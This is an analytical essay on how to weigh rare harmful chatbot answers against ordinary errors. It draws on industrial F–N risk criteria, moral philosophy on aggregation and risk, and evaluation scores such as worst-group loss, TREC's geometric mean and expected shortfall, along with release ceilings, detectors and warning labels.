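A company that wants no more than 100 harmful answers a day needs a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 if it receives a million queries a day, and at most one in 10 million if it receives a billion. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take a test of 30,000 answers with no harmful ones at a million queries a day, and 30 million at a billion.

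That argument for being more careful with large products assumes that the company should limit the total number of failures. Someone who accepts the scale-invariance argument would judge both products by their failure rates, so the same test would be enough for both. Even if the company limits the total, the larger test is no greater burden relative to the product's size, since 30,000 and 30 million are each 3% of one day's queries for that product.

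Grading the answers is the harder problem, and more money may not solve it. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models systematically overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The smaller the failure rate a company has to verify, the more these missed errors matter.

Scale can also make failures easier to discover after a release. Suppose a company notices a problem once 100 people have received a bad answer, and then needs a week to fix it. If its product gives the bad answer 1,000 times a day, it will give about 7,100 bad answers before the problem is fixed. If the product has a thousandth as many users and gives the bad answer once a day, the company will take 100 days to notice, and the total will be 107. The larger product therefore produces about 66 times as many failures with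 a thousand times as many users.

This advantage depends on people realizing that they have been misled. Users quickly spotted the advice to eat rocks, but a parent who believes a reassuring answer about a fake supplement has no reason to report it.

### Harms that grow faster than the audience

Some harms can more than double when twice as many people believe the same falsehood. A bank can pay a hundred customers who withdraw their money because of a false rumor that it is failing, but perhaps not a hundred thousand on the same afternoon. If a few parents refuse a vaccine because of a bad answer, the vaccinated people around their children still provide some protection, but if many refuse, an outbreak can start. A false voting date that reaches 500 people will seldom change the result of an election, but one that reaches 500,000 might. Harms like these would justify giving extra weight to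 failures in a widely used product.

These analogies don't measure harm from chatbots, and many harms don't behave this way. If each person who follows a wrong drug dose is poisoned separately, doubling the number of people doubles the harm. Some harms even grow more slowly than the audience. Once everyone in a person's town believes a false accusation against them, a thousand more believers on another continent may add little harm.

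The argument also requires many people to be misled about the same thing. A thousand wrong answers to obscure questions, each misleading one person, won't cause a bank run. The argument therefore applies to breaking news and search directives, which can lead many people to the same data void, but not to scattered failures on obscure questions.

### Limits on accidents that kill many people at once

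Engineers have long debated whether a large accident should count for more than its number of deaths. They often describe the danger from a chemical plant or a dam with an F–N curve, a graph of how often accidents kill at least *n* people. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and require the curve to stay below it. TU Delft gives the general form as

*F*(*n*) ≤ *C*/*n*^α,

where *F*(*n*) is the yearly frequency of accidents with *n* or more deaths, *C* sets the height of the line and α its steepness. If α is 1, the line is risk neutral, and an accident that kills ten times as many people may happen a tenth as often. If α is 2, the line is risk averse, and such an accident may happen only a hundredth as often. The line that Dutch authorities used for industrial plants had a *C* of 0.001 and an α of 2.

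| Deaths in one accident | Limit with α = 1 | Dutch line, with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

The British criterion is a single point. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency was above one in 5,000 a year. The Dutch line allows one in 2.5 million for the same number of deaths, which is 500 times stricter. But the two limits were applied differently. British operators below the limit still had to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, while Dutch authorities could permit a plant above the line if they gave reasons.

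These rules give extra weight to events that kill many people. In HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, societal risk means "large numbers of people being killed in one go". If a hundred people die on different days after asking a chatbot different questions, that counts as a hundred events with one death each, so the steeper line gives them no extra weight. HSE also warned that its criterion might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and it is less likely to be valid for a kind of product that didn't exist in 2001.

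The rules fit AI better when one error harms many people at once. Suppose a river floods, thousands of people ask the same chatbot which road is open, and it repeats a false post. If ten times as many residents use the chatbot, ten times as many might drive into the water. A risk-averse line would require the error to be a hundred times rarer. Anyone who accepts such a line has a principled reason to give this kind of failure more weight as the number of users grows.

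Another Dutch proposal, from an official committee on flood defenses, does cover separate deaths. It would set a national limit for each hazardous activity on the expected number of deaths per year plus three standard deviations. For an activity about as voluntary as driving, the limit would be 100. At 1,000 sales, the imaginary car has a total of about 0.3 and passes. At 10 million sales, the expected number of deaths is 100 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the total is 130 and the car fails.

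Adding the standard deviation penalizes shared failures. Suppose two products each cause an average of ten deaths a year. In the first, the deaths are independent, so the standard deviation is about 3.2, and the average plus three standard deviations is 19.5. In the second, there is a 1% chance each year of one error that kills 1,000 people. The standard deviation is then 99.5 and the total is 308.5, so only the first product passes. TU Delft's example misses this difference because its formula omits a square. It gives a standard deviation of about 0.1 for both a 1% chance of one death and a 0.01% chance of 100 deaths, but the second figure should be 1.0.

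A fixed limit on the total makes the number of users decisive, but it leaves out what those users gain. If a regulator applied the limit to each product separately, the same car sold under two brands, with 5 million sales each, would pass with totals of about 71 per brand, even though splitting the brand would not make anyone safer.

F–N lines have a related flaw. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that such lines lead to inconsistent decisions and that regulators should minimize average harm instead. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example in which accidents that kill *n* or more people may happen at most 1/*n* times a year at each plant. One plant has an accident that kills ten people once every ten years, and another has one that kills 100 people once a century,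 so each is at its limit. If a regulator treats them as one system and adds their limits together, the combined risk is only 55% of what the rule allows, even though the plants haven't changed.

Regulators have since relied less on these lines. HSE wrote that research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents and that expected deaths had become its preferred measure. The Dutch Environment and Planning Act, which took effect in 2024, no longer requires a calculated F–N curve, according to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a fact sheet from BrandweerBRZO, a national center of expertise in the Dutch fire service. Authorities must still consider the chance that one incident kills ten or more people, and some local rules, such as those in one municipal gazette, Gemeenteblad (2026), keep a reference value for it. Industrial safety therefore offers limited support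 for counting a death more heavily because other people died too, and almost none when the deaths are unconnected.

### What users would read instead

All these calculations count a harmful answer as harm added by the chatbot. But without a chatbot, the same person might type the same words into a search engine and find the same bad pages. Guerra and colleagues argue that ordinary search gives users more warning signs, but they didn't compare the two directly. In experiments by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, searching the web made people more likely to believe false articles, so ordinary search is hardly a safe alternative.

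Suppose 1.5% of the people who enter a void through ordinary search come away with a harmful belief. Then 75,000 of the 5 million void queries in the example would have led to a harmful belief without any chatbot. Model A, with 100,000 harmful answers, adds 25,000 to that number, while model B, with 10,000, prevents 65,000. This comparison matters a lot for deciding whether to release model A at all, but it doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because B gives 90,000 fewer harmful answers regardless.

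It does matter if B achieves its low rate by refusing to answer, because refusals can make a model look more reliable than it is. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models recommended software packages that don't exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of faulty responses, at 2.15%, partly because it refused 31.5% of the prompts. But 5.02% of the packages it named were invented, the highest rate of the five.

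People who get a refusal may look for an answer elsewhere. Suppose B refuses 60% of void queries, and all 3 million people it turns away use ordinary search instead. If search misled 1.5% of them, that would be 45,000 people. B's advantage over A would shrink from 90,000 cases to 45,000, and a harmful answer would have to be about 221 times as bad as an ordinary error to justify choosing B. If half of the refusals also withheld a useful answer, and each of those counted as an ordinary error, the threshold would rise to about 254.

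## When the failures fall on the same few people

In the comparison of two models, model A gave 100,000 harmful answers per billion queries, but that total doesn't show who received them. If the answers were spread at random over a billion users, about five people would get two and nearly everyone else affected would get one. But 10,000 people could instead get ten each, perhaps because they keep asking about a subject with few reliable pages.

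The expected harm is the same in both cases if every harmful answer does equal damage no matter who receives it, but often it won't. Someone who loses $1,000 to a scam ten times may lose their home, which is more than ten times as bad as losing $1,000 once. Other harms work the opposite way. Suppose each harmful answer has a 10% chance of killing the person who gets it. If 100,000 people get one each, about 10,000 die. If 10,000 people get ten each, about 6,500 die, because a person can die only once. The second pattern is better by number of deaths, but each of those 10,000 people faces a 65% chance of death instead of 10%. Whether that should matter depends partly on whether losses to different people add up the way losses within one life do.

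### Whether separate losses add up

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) argues that the number of people who could be saved should not decide whom we save. He imagines owning a supply of a life-saving drug. Five strangers need a fifth of it each, and a sixth, David, needs all of it. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek infers that another owner may give it to David too, so nobody has a duty to save the five unless a promise or a special relationship creates one. He imagines David responding to the claim that five deaths are worse than one by asking, "Worse for whom?" None of the five would lose more because the other four also died. If Taurek had no preference among the six, he would toss a coin, and he would do the same for fifty people against one.

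On Taurek's view, it makes no difference whether 100,000 people or 10,000 suffer the same harm. The natural comparison is between one person's ten harms and another person's single harm. Taurek doesn't argue that we must always prevent the larger loss, but he says he would spare the person who stood to lose much more.

In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Parfit rejected both parts of the argument. David may be entitled to favor his own life, but that doesn't entitle a third party to favor it. Parfit also pointed out that people understand how one person could suffer more from fifty headaches than from one migraine. The total suffering is about the same if fifty people each have one equally bad headache. People who would still prevent one great harm before many small ones may be giving priority to whoever would be worst off.

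Parfit judged who is worst off over whole lives, so on his view past suffering strengthens a person's claim to be spared further suffering. A user who has already received nine harmful answers would then have a stronger claim to be spared the next one than a user who has received none, even if a tenth harmful answer does no more damage than a first.

Prioritarians hold a more gradual version of this view, in which an improvement matters more the worse off the person is. Suppose everyone starts with a well-being of 100, each harmful answer removes 5, and the moral value of a person's well-being is its square root. If 100,000 people get one harmful answer each, or 10,000 people get ten each, the total loss of well-being is 500,000 either way. But the loss of moral value is about 25,300 in the first case and about 29,300 in the second, which is 16% more. Any other formula that gave more weight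 to people who were worse off would also make the second case worse, though by a different percentage.

Taurek's argument also applies poorly to companies, because he set special obligations aside. He accepted that an army doctor would owe the drug to five of the army's soldiers. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has obligations to all its users, so it can't easily claim the freedom he gives a stranger who owns the drug.

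### Ten minutes for a billion users

Suppose that each year a chatbot saves each of a billion users ten minutes, and its wrong answers kill 100 of them. At the earlier values of 20p a minute and £1.65 million per death, the benefit is £2 billion and the harm is £165 million. Someone who adds up benefits and harms would release it. So would a prioritarian, unless they gave the deaths more than about 12 times their ordinary weight.

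*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes a well-known thought experiment that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon devised against this kind of sum. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station with a mashed hand, receiving extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. His injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon argued that the viewers' small pleasures can't add up to a reason to leave Jones there. Bertram doubted that the example matched most people's moral convictions.

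In Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. He originally compared each person's reason for rejecting a principle with only the strongest single reason on the other side. No viewer stood to lose as much as Jones, so the number of viewers was irrelevant. The same method made it hard to explain why a rescuer should save five strangers on one rock before a single stranger on another. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon now considers this method a mistake. In his revised theory, equal reasons balance one another, so the single stranger's reason balances that of one of the five, and the reasons of the other four justify saving the five.

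Scanlon still wouldn't add up the viewers' pleasures, but for a different reason. He first asks whether an interest is relevant to the decision, which depends on the relation between the people involved as well as on how much each has at stake. A television company may owe its viewers an uninterrupted match, but relieving Jones's pain is a good enough reason to disappoint them. The number of viewers does count, however, when the company schedules routine maintenance. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company could consider a billion users' ten minutes when choosing when to take the service offline, but not when deciding whether to accept 100 deaths. Scanlon admits that he has no general account of relevance, and that treating relevance as a moral question makes his theory explain less.

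Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test of relevance. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim. The claim is stronger if the person would gain more, or would otherwise be worse off. It counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the largest total of the claims that count. Philosophers call this limited aggregation.

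Voorhoeve tests whether a claim is strong enough by imagining its holder choosing between their own interest and a stranger's, with as much concern for themselves as morality allows. A person may save themselves from paraplegia even if a stranger dies as a result, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Saving ten minutes a year fails the test even more clearly, so the company shouldn't release the chatbot if it causes the 100 deaths.

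Many people seem to share these judgments. Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64% said enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. Another 31% said neither could, and 4% said both could. Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative even of philosophers.

Real chatbots can also provide large benefits. If this one persuaded 300 people a year to get treatment that saved their lives, those people's claims would be as strong as those of the 100 it killed, and both Voorhoeve and Scanlon would count them. That wouldn't settle the matter, because these theories are mainly about whom to rescue. Tomlin notes in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) that a duty to save a larger group doesn't imply permission to kill someone to save them. A company whose product gives a fatal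 answer is closer to causing a death than to failing to prevent one.

Tomlin also shows that limited aggregation has trouble with mixtures of large and small harms, which most release decisions involve. Suppose ten severe impairments outweigh one death, ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, and mild impairments are too small to count against a death. A rescuer who can save either one person from death or ten from severe impairment should save the ten. Now add ten people facing mild impairment to each group. If a claim counts only when it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim in the other group, the mild impairments on the dying person's side count because they compete with severe ones, but those on the other side don't because they compete with a death. If a death is as bad as nine and a half severe impairments, the rescuer should now save the dying person's group,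 even though both groups gained the same claims.

Comparing every claim with the strongest claim in either group avoids this reversal, but Tomlin argues that it also has counterintuitive results. Joe Horton raises a related objection that, on some versions of limited aggregation, combining two choices can turn the losing groups into the winning ones. A company might then reach different conclusions about two updates depending on whether it released them together or separately. Hart argues in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that the objection isn't fatal.

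### Judging a risk before or after the harm

The rescuers know that Jones is suffering, but when a company releases a chatbot, nobody knows which users will die. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) describes two ways to handle this. On the ex ante view, which Frick (2015) defends in *Contractualism and social risk*, decision-makers should go by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. On the ex post view, if somebody is certain to suffer a grave harm, decision-makers should treat the case as though they already knew who it would be.

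In the chatbot example, each user has a one-in-10-million chance of dying. At £1.65 million per death, that risk costs each user 16.5p, while the time saved is worth £2. Everyone can expect to gain, so the ex ante view supports the release without adding up benefits to different people. On the ex post view, the company shouldn't release the chatbot, because some users will almost certainly die so that others can save ten minutes.

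The ex post view seems to forbid far too much. Francis describes a vaccine that protects 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease and gives each a one-in-a-million risk of death. Vaccination may be in every child's interest beforehand, yet about 100 children will die. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) argues that objections based on actual outcomes make it hard to justify the risks of most public policy. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, goes further and concludes that many supposed alternatives to aggregation are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. Almost any product with a billion users would be hard to justify on the ex post view. If a kettle had a one-in-100-million chance of killing each owner, a billion kettles would kill about ten people, and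 no owner's benefit from a kettle is comparable to a life.

Francis finds the vaccine objection persuasive but not decisive, because one could hold that the actual interests of the children who die matter more than their prospects beforehand. Someone who also wants people to keep using kettles will find that reply harder to accept.

The ex ante view has the opposite weakness, because it gives no extra protection to victims whom nobody can identify in advance. Suppose a lottery will select 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to die, and a rescuer can save either those 800 or one Californian named Ted. Ted faces certain death, while each New Yorker's risk is one in 10,000. Someone who compares individual prospects would save Ted, which Francis considers plainly wrong. A company could face a similar choice if it had time before a release to fix only one of two faults, one that would kill a known user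 and another that would kill 800 unknown users.

Frick accepts that the 800 should come first and says that people's well-being gives us moral reasons separate from their individual claims. Francis replies that these reasons would have to let many deaths outweigh fewer deaths without letting many headaches outweigh a death. A theory of well-being that could do this would already give the right answers, so the individual claims would add little. Francis instead counts a small risk of death as relevant to a certain death, so enough people at risk can outweigh one person who is sure to die.

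The two views also differ on the original 100,000 harmful answers. If nobody can predict who will get them, each user has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting one when they are spread out, or a one-in-100,000 chance of getting ten when they are concentrated. The expected number per user is the same, so the ex ante view gives no reason to prefer either pattern unless repetition makes the harm worse. On the ex post view, spreading the answers out is better, because a person who gets ten has a stronger complaint than anyone who gets one.

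Rare failures also raise the question of what a company owes the people they harm. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated. If the risk was fair to a user beforehand, being harmed by it doesn't seem to give them a complaint. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that actually happen and the risks people have to live under. That seems closer to how people judge real products, since they can accept that a company was right to sell something and still expect it to pay the people it injures.

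### When a company can predict who will lose

Suppose all 100 deaths occur among a million users who write in a language with few reliable medical pages. The total is unchanged, but each of these users now faces a one in 10,000 risk of death, valued at £165, in return for £2 of saved time. Everyone else gets the £2 with no risk. The ex ante view now counts against the release, because each of the million has far more at stake than any other user.

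| How the company judges the release | Nobody can predict who will die | All deaths fall within a known group |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up costs and benefits | Release | Release |
| Priority to the worse off | Release, unless deaths get over 12 times their ordinary weight | The same, but the weight is higher if the group is already worse off |
| Ex ante view | Release | Don't release |
| Ex post view, with or without limited aggregation | Don't release | Don't release |

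The table compares only a full release with no release, but knowing who is at risk gives the company other options. It could release the chatbot everywhere except in that language. The million users would lose time savings worth £2 million, and the company would prevent £165 million of harm. Even someone who only adds up costs and benefits should prefer that to a full release. Better still, the company could keep the service in that language and turn off only the medical answers until it had fixed them.

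Digital literacy is harder to act on than language because a company can't see it directly. But in the experiments by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, people with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste in a headline, so a company can treat pasted headlines with more care without knowing who is less literate.

The ex ante view could give companies a reason not to look for such groups. If a person's prospects depend on what the company knows, a company that never compares its failure rates across languages can say that everyone faces a risk of one in 10 million. Defenders of the view can avoid this by using the risk that people actually face, or the risk that a reasonable investigation would reveal. But the more precisely a company can predict who will be harmed, the closer the ex ante view comes to the ex post view, since with perfect prediction 100 particular people would face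 certain death.

People in a known high-risk group may also lose something even if they are never harmed. Scanlon argues that people have reason to want both to avoid harm and to have justified confidence that others won't harm them. A user who learned that medical answers in their language were unusually dangerous would have to doubt the correct ones too.

### People who choose unreliable sources

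Some people seek out unreliable websites, while others reach them by pasting in a headline to check it. Scanlon's account of choice only partly supports the view that the first group has a weaker claim to protection because it chose the risk. He argues that people who make a promise have little ground to object to keeping it, because having the choice let them avoid the burden if they didn't want it.

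Someone who types the name of a website and gets that website had this protection. They could have gone elsewhere, so they have little reason to complain that the search engine took them there. The person who pasted a headline chose the words but couldn't have known which pages they would bring up. That person was also taking a sensible precaution, which it would be strange to hold against them.

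Users who choose a source don't thereby agree to be misled, however. If a user asks what a particular site recommends for a fever and the chatbot reports it accurately, naming the site, the user has less reason to complain if the advice is wrong. But if the chatbot itself adds that the recommended dose is safe, the user didn't choose that claim. Being able to choose also does little to protect someone in a mental health crisis who asks a chatbot to confirm a delusion. And some people who type a site's name are checking a story from it, so a company that gave less protection to users who seem to be seeking out a site's claims would also give less to some who are checking them.

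Other people may suffer for what a user chose. A parent who seeks out false claims about a vaccine puts a child at risk, though the child had no part in the search. If Dylann Roof's searches contributed to the murders in Charleston, his choice of words is not a reason to count the deaths of the nine people he killed any less.

Suppose seekers and checkers each receive 50 harmful answers, and each answer does one unit of harm to the user and two to other people. The total harm is 150 units for each group. If the company counts the seekers' own harm at half its value, their total falls only to 125. If seekers were also twice as likely as checkers to hurt others by acting on the answers, the harm to other people would be 200 units and the seekers' total would be 225. The company would then have more reason to prevent failures that reach seekers than those that reach checkers, even though it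 gave less weight to the seekers' own harm.

Risk to third parties also weakens the ex ante case for releasing a product. A company can tell its users that the time they save is worth more than the risk they run, but someone who never uses the chatbot bears the risk without getting the benefit.

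## Scores and release rules that give weight to rare failures

A company that thinks rare harmful answers deserve extra weight needs a score or release rule that gives them that weight. In the earlier comparison, model A makes fewer ordinary errors than model B but gives a harmful answer to one query in 10,000, compared with one in 100,000 for model B. Suppose a score assigns 1 penalty point to an ordinary error, 100 to a harmful answer and none to an acceptable answer.

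### Severity-weighted failure rate

The simplest alternative to a plain average is the expected harm per query, or mean loss:

A: 0.04975 × 1 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.0598

B: 0.0597 × 1 + 0.00001 × 100 = 0.0607

Model A does slightly better, but only because a severity weight of 100 is below the earlier threshold of about 111. At a weight of 120, model B does better, with a score of 0.0609 against model A's 0.0618. Nobody can measure the severity of harmful answers to within 20%, especially when the category includes both false rumors and fatal drug doses.

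A company could set the severity at 200 to express extra concern. But that number would mix an estimate of the damage an answer does with a judgment about how much extra weight the damage deserves, so outsiders couldn't check the estimate.

### Worst-group score

A worst-group score divides the queries into groups and judges the model by the group with the highest mean loss. In data voids, model A's mean loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2 and model B's is 0.2. For ordinary queries, A's is 0.05 and B's is 0.06. Voids are the worst group for both models, so B scores much better.

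Without severity weights, the ranking reverses and model A wins. A gives acceptable answers to 98% of void queries but only 95% of ordinary ones, so ordinary queries become its worst group. They are also B's worst group, at 94%.

The score also depends on how the company draws the groups. Sorting queries by topic would scatter the voids among health, politics and sports, where they could disappear into each topic's average. Dividing the queries more finely can make the worst group look bad by chance. If a company tests 100 groups with 200 queries each, and the true failure rate is 2% in all of them, the worst group will typically show about ten failures, or 5%. Group size also has no effect on the score, so ten users with an unusual problem could decide whether a billion people get a new model.

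### The geometric mean in search testing

Search engineers had to deal with queries their systems handled badly long before chatbots existed. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, a series of tests in which research groups compare their search systems. *Overview of the TREC 2003 Robust Retrieval Track*, by Voorhees, describes a new competition that focused on the topics these systems handled worst. "Users remember abject failures," Voorhees wrote, and a few such failures can make people give up on a system, even though they barely lower its average score across topics.

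The competition's organizers eventually adopted the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores for *n* topics together and takes the *n*th root:

(*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a system scores 0.50 on one topic and 0.02 on another. Its ordinary mean is 0.26 and its geometric mean is 0.10. Raising either score by 0.02 lifts the ordinary mean to 0.27, but the geometric mean rises to 0.14 if the lower score improves and only to 0.102 if the higher one does.

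*Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track* (Voorhees, 2005) uses 250 topics to compare measures that emphasize failures. The geometric mean looked promising because it was more stable for a given number of topics. It became the main measure in the 2005 competition, which used 50 topics already known to be difficult (Voorhees, *Overview of the TREC 2005 Robust Retrieval Track*).

The geometric mean widened the gap between two entries from 2005. NIST's *Robust track results* lists an ordinary mean of 0.160 and a geometric mean of 0.066 for an entry from RMIT University, and 0.187 and 0.110 for one from Indiana University. Indiana's lead is 17% on the ordinary mean and 66% on the geometric mean, which suggests that its system did much better on the hardest topics. But RMIT's system put slightly more relevant documents in its first five results, 2.1 on average compared with 1.9, so someone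 who read only those might have preferred it.

The geometric mean is less useful for chatbots. It separates a score of 0.02 from one of 0.04 very well, but barely distinguishes 98% from 99.8%, which is the gap between A and B in voids. A single score of zero also makes the whole product zero, so testers replace zeros with a small number such as 0.00001. If every answer either passes or fails, and a share *f* of them fail, the geometric mean is 0.00001^*f*. This ranks models in the same order as the plain failure rate and gives harmful answers no extra weight.

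### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average loss across a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of all cases. Banks use it to judge how much they could lose in bad market conditions. A tester can calculate it for a chatbot by averaging the losses from the worst 1% of its answers.

Out of a million answers, the worst 1% is 10,000. For model A, these include 100 harmful answers and 9,900 ordinary errors:

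(100 × 100 + 9,900 × 1)/10,000 = 1.99

For model B, the worst 1% of answers consist of 10 harmful answers and 9,990 ordinary errors, which gives a score of 1.10. B now scores clearly better, although the models and the severities are the same as before. Both models make more than enough ordinary errors to fill the rest of the worst 1%, so B's 9,950 extra errors per million queries don't affect its score.

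That is also the weakness of expected shortfall. If a harmful answer were only twice as bad as an ordinary error, B would still score better, 1.001 to 1.01. The company would then be accepting about 111 ordinary errors for each harmful answer it avoided.

A company can reduce this problem by adding a fraction of the expected shortfall to the mean loss. If it adds a tenth of the shortfall, B wins when a harmful answer is at least about 11 times as bad as an ordinary error, rather than 111 times. The company is then weighing the harm more than in proportion, because it will accept 111 ordinary errors to avoid one harmful answer that it considers only 11 times as bad.

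The choice of 1% matters as much as the choice of 100.

| Fraction of answers | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the mean loss) | 0.0598 | 0.0607 | A |
| Worst 10% | 0.598 | 0.607 | A |
| Worst 5% | 1.20 | 1.02 | B |
| Worst 1% | 1.99 | 1.10 | B |
| Worst 0.01% | 100 | 10.9 | B |
| Worst 0.001% | 100 | 100 | tie |

The ranking of the two models reverses when the fraction reaches about 5.9%, because larger fractions include B's extra ordinary errors. At 0.001%, every answer in the fraction is harmful for both models, so both get the same score. There is no technical argument that 1% is the right fraction, and a company that chose the fraction after seeing the results could choose which model wins.

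Small samples make tail scores very noisy. In a test of 10,000 random queries, model A gives one harmful answer on average. It has a 37% chance of giving none, for a score of 1.00, and a 26% chance of giving two or more, for a score of at least 2.98. If the company tested each model on a separate sample of this size, the two would tie about 37% of the time, and A would look better about 4% of the time. With a million queries each, A's score would usually be within 0.2 of 1.99 and B's within 0.06 of 1.10, so the difference would be obvious.

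The mean loss isn't necessarily easier to measure, because the models are so close on that score that a test with a million queries per model would still rank them in the wrong order about one time in five. Testing voids separately would help with both scores, but only if the grader can recognize harmful answers.

Expected shortfall can also be calculated over people, which would show whether failures fall on the same few users. In the earlier example, either 100,000 people got one harmful answer each or 10,000 people got ten each. The worst-affected 10,000 users average one harmful answer in the first case and ten in the second. The worst-affected 100,000 average one in both cases, so here too the choice of fraction can hide the difference.

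### Totals, ceilings and safeguards

A company that releases the model with the lower weighted total would choose model A if the total included only the mean loss, but model B if it also included a tenth of the expected shortfall.

Under a ceiling on harmful answers, better ordinary answers can't make up for too many harmful ones. Suppose the company won't release a model that gives harmful answers to more than one query in 50,000. Model B passes and model A fails, and the company doesn't have to decide how many ordinary errors equal one harmful answer. But a tiny difference in the rate of harmful answers can decide whether a model passes. A ceiling also gives developers a reason to make the model refuse more questions, so the company needs to set a minimum standard for useful answers too.

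Proving that a model meets the ceiling is difficult too. By the rule of three, a test of 150,000 answers with no harmful ones would be enough. But B would have only a 22% chance of passing, so the company would usually reject a model that was twice as safe as it needed to be. A test of a million answers that allowed up to 12 harmful ones would be just as strict, and B would pass it about 79% of the time.

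A company can also keep model A and add safeguards for queries that look like voids. Suppose a detector catches 90% of voids, and the chatbot declines to answer whenever the detector flags a query. Model A's harmful answers would fall from 100,000 per billion queries to 10,000, the same as model B's. The downside depends on how many ordinary queries the detector flags by mistake. The table counts each refusal as an ordinary error.

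| | Harmful answers per billion queries | Mean loss | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100,000 | 0.0598 | 1.99 |
| Model B | 10,000 | 0.0607 | 1.10 |
| Model A with a detector that flags 1% of ordinary queries | 10,000 | 0.0647 | 1.10 |
| Model A with a detector that flags 0.1% of ordinary queries | 10,000 | 0.0562 | 1.10 |

Model A with the more accurate detector does better than B on the mean loss and equally well on the other two measures, but with the less accurate detector it has the worst mean loss of all. A better detector could therefore make it unnecessary to choose between A and B, though the calculation assumes that people who get a refusal don't find the same bad information elsewhere.

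Building such a detector is an old problem. Systems in the 2004 TREC competition had to predict which topics they would do worst on. The most promising way to improve bad results in that competition was to draw on other collections of text, such as the web. But a chatbot that already searches the web has no larger collection to turn to when it finds a void.

Finally, a company can release a model in stages. If 1% of users get it first and they ask 10 million queries a day, model A will produce about 1,000 harmful answers a day instead of 100,000. A failure that happens once in a million queries, too rare for OpenAI's deployment simulation to measure, would occur about ten times a day. But staging only helps if somebody notices the failures, and it will miss voids that manipulators create after the full release, when there are enough users to make the effort worthwhile.

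### Whether warnings help

A warning is less drastic than a refusal because the user still gets the answer. Google took this approach with its banners for weak search results. Evidence suggests that general warnings have small effects and can reduce trust in good information.

In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024) showed 1,200 Americans imitation Google results about COVID-19 questions on which medical sources disagreed, such as the value of wearing two masks. Some participants saw Google's banner for rapidly changing results, some saw the researchers' own banner, which said the sources' reputations were unknown, and the rest saw no banner. Google's banner had no effect on trust. The researchers' banner lowered trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47 on a five-point scale.

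The experiment can't show whether that banner also protected people from false results. Too few participants rated the false results, and trust in these was already close to the minimum because they contained blatantly false claims, such as that COVID-19 was a hoax. The banner also appeared above pages on which at least nine of the ten results were accurate. In a real data void, most results might be bad, and lower trust in all of them could be an improvement.

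Labels on individual claims have a better record. *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (2024) found across 21 experiments that labeling specific posts as false made people less likely to believe or share them, even if they strongly distrusted fact-checkers. But someone must check a claim before it can be labeled, and in a data void it's unlikely that anyone has.

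Studies of chatbots have had mostly discouraging results:

- *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners on 2,610 people who talked to a chatbot that flattered them. A notice that they were talking to an AI had no significant effect on how they saw it. Explicit warnings about flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did little to stop people from taking the chatbot's advice.
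- *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that disclaimers on AI-generated information did not substantially reduce trust. One participant became more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.
- Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with different labels for confidence and sources. The labels had a small effect on what people thought of the chatbot, which disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. People were skeptical of medical answers whatever the label.

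In interviews, Warren and colleagues also found that people disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while one participant thought it showed how accurately the chatbot had reported its source. Confusing the two could be dangerous in a data void, because a chatbot can accurately report a seller's false page.

A warning that makes people doubt right and wrong answers equally can do more harm than good if it appears too often. Suppose model A adds a warning to each query that the detector flags, instead of refusing, and 5% of readers then reject the answer. With the less accurate detector, the warning would stop 4,500 harmful answers per billion queries from misleading anyone, which is as valuable as preventing 450,000 ordinary errors. But readers would also reject about 690,000 correct answers. With the more accurate detector, they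 would reject only about 270,000, so the warning would do more good than harm.

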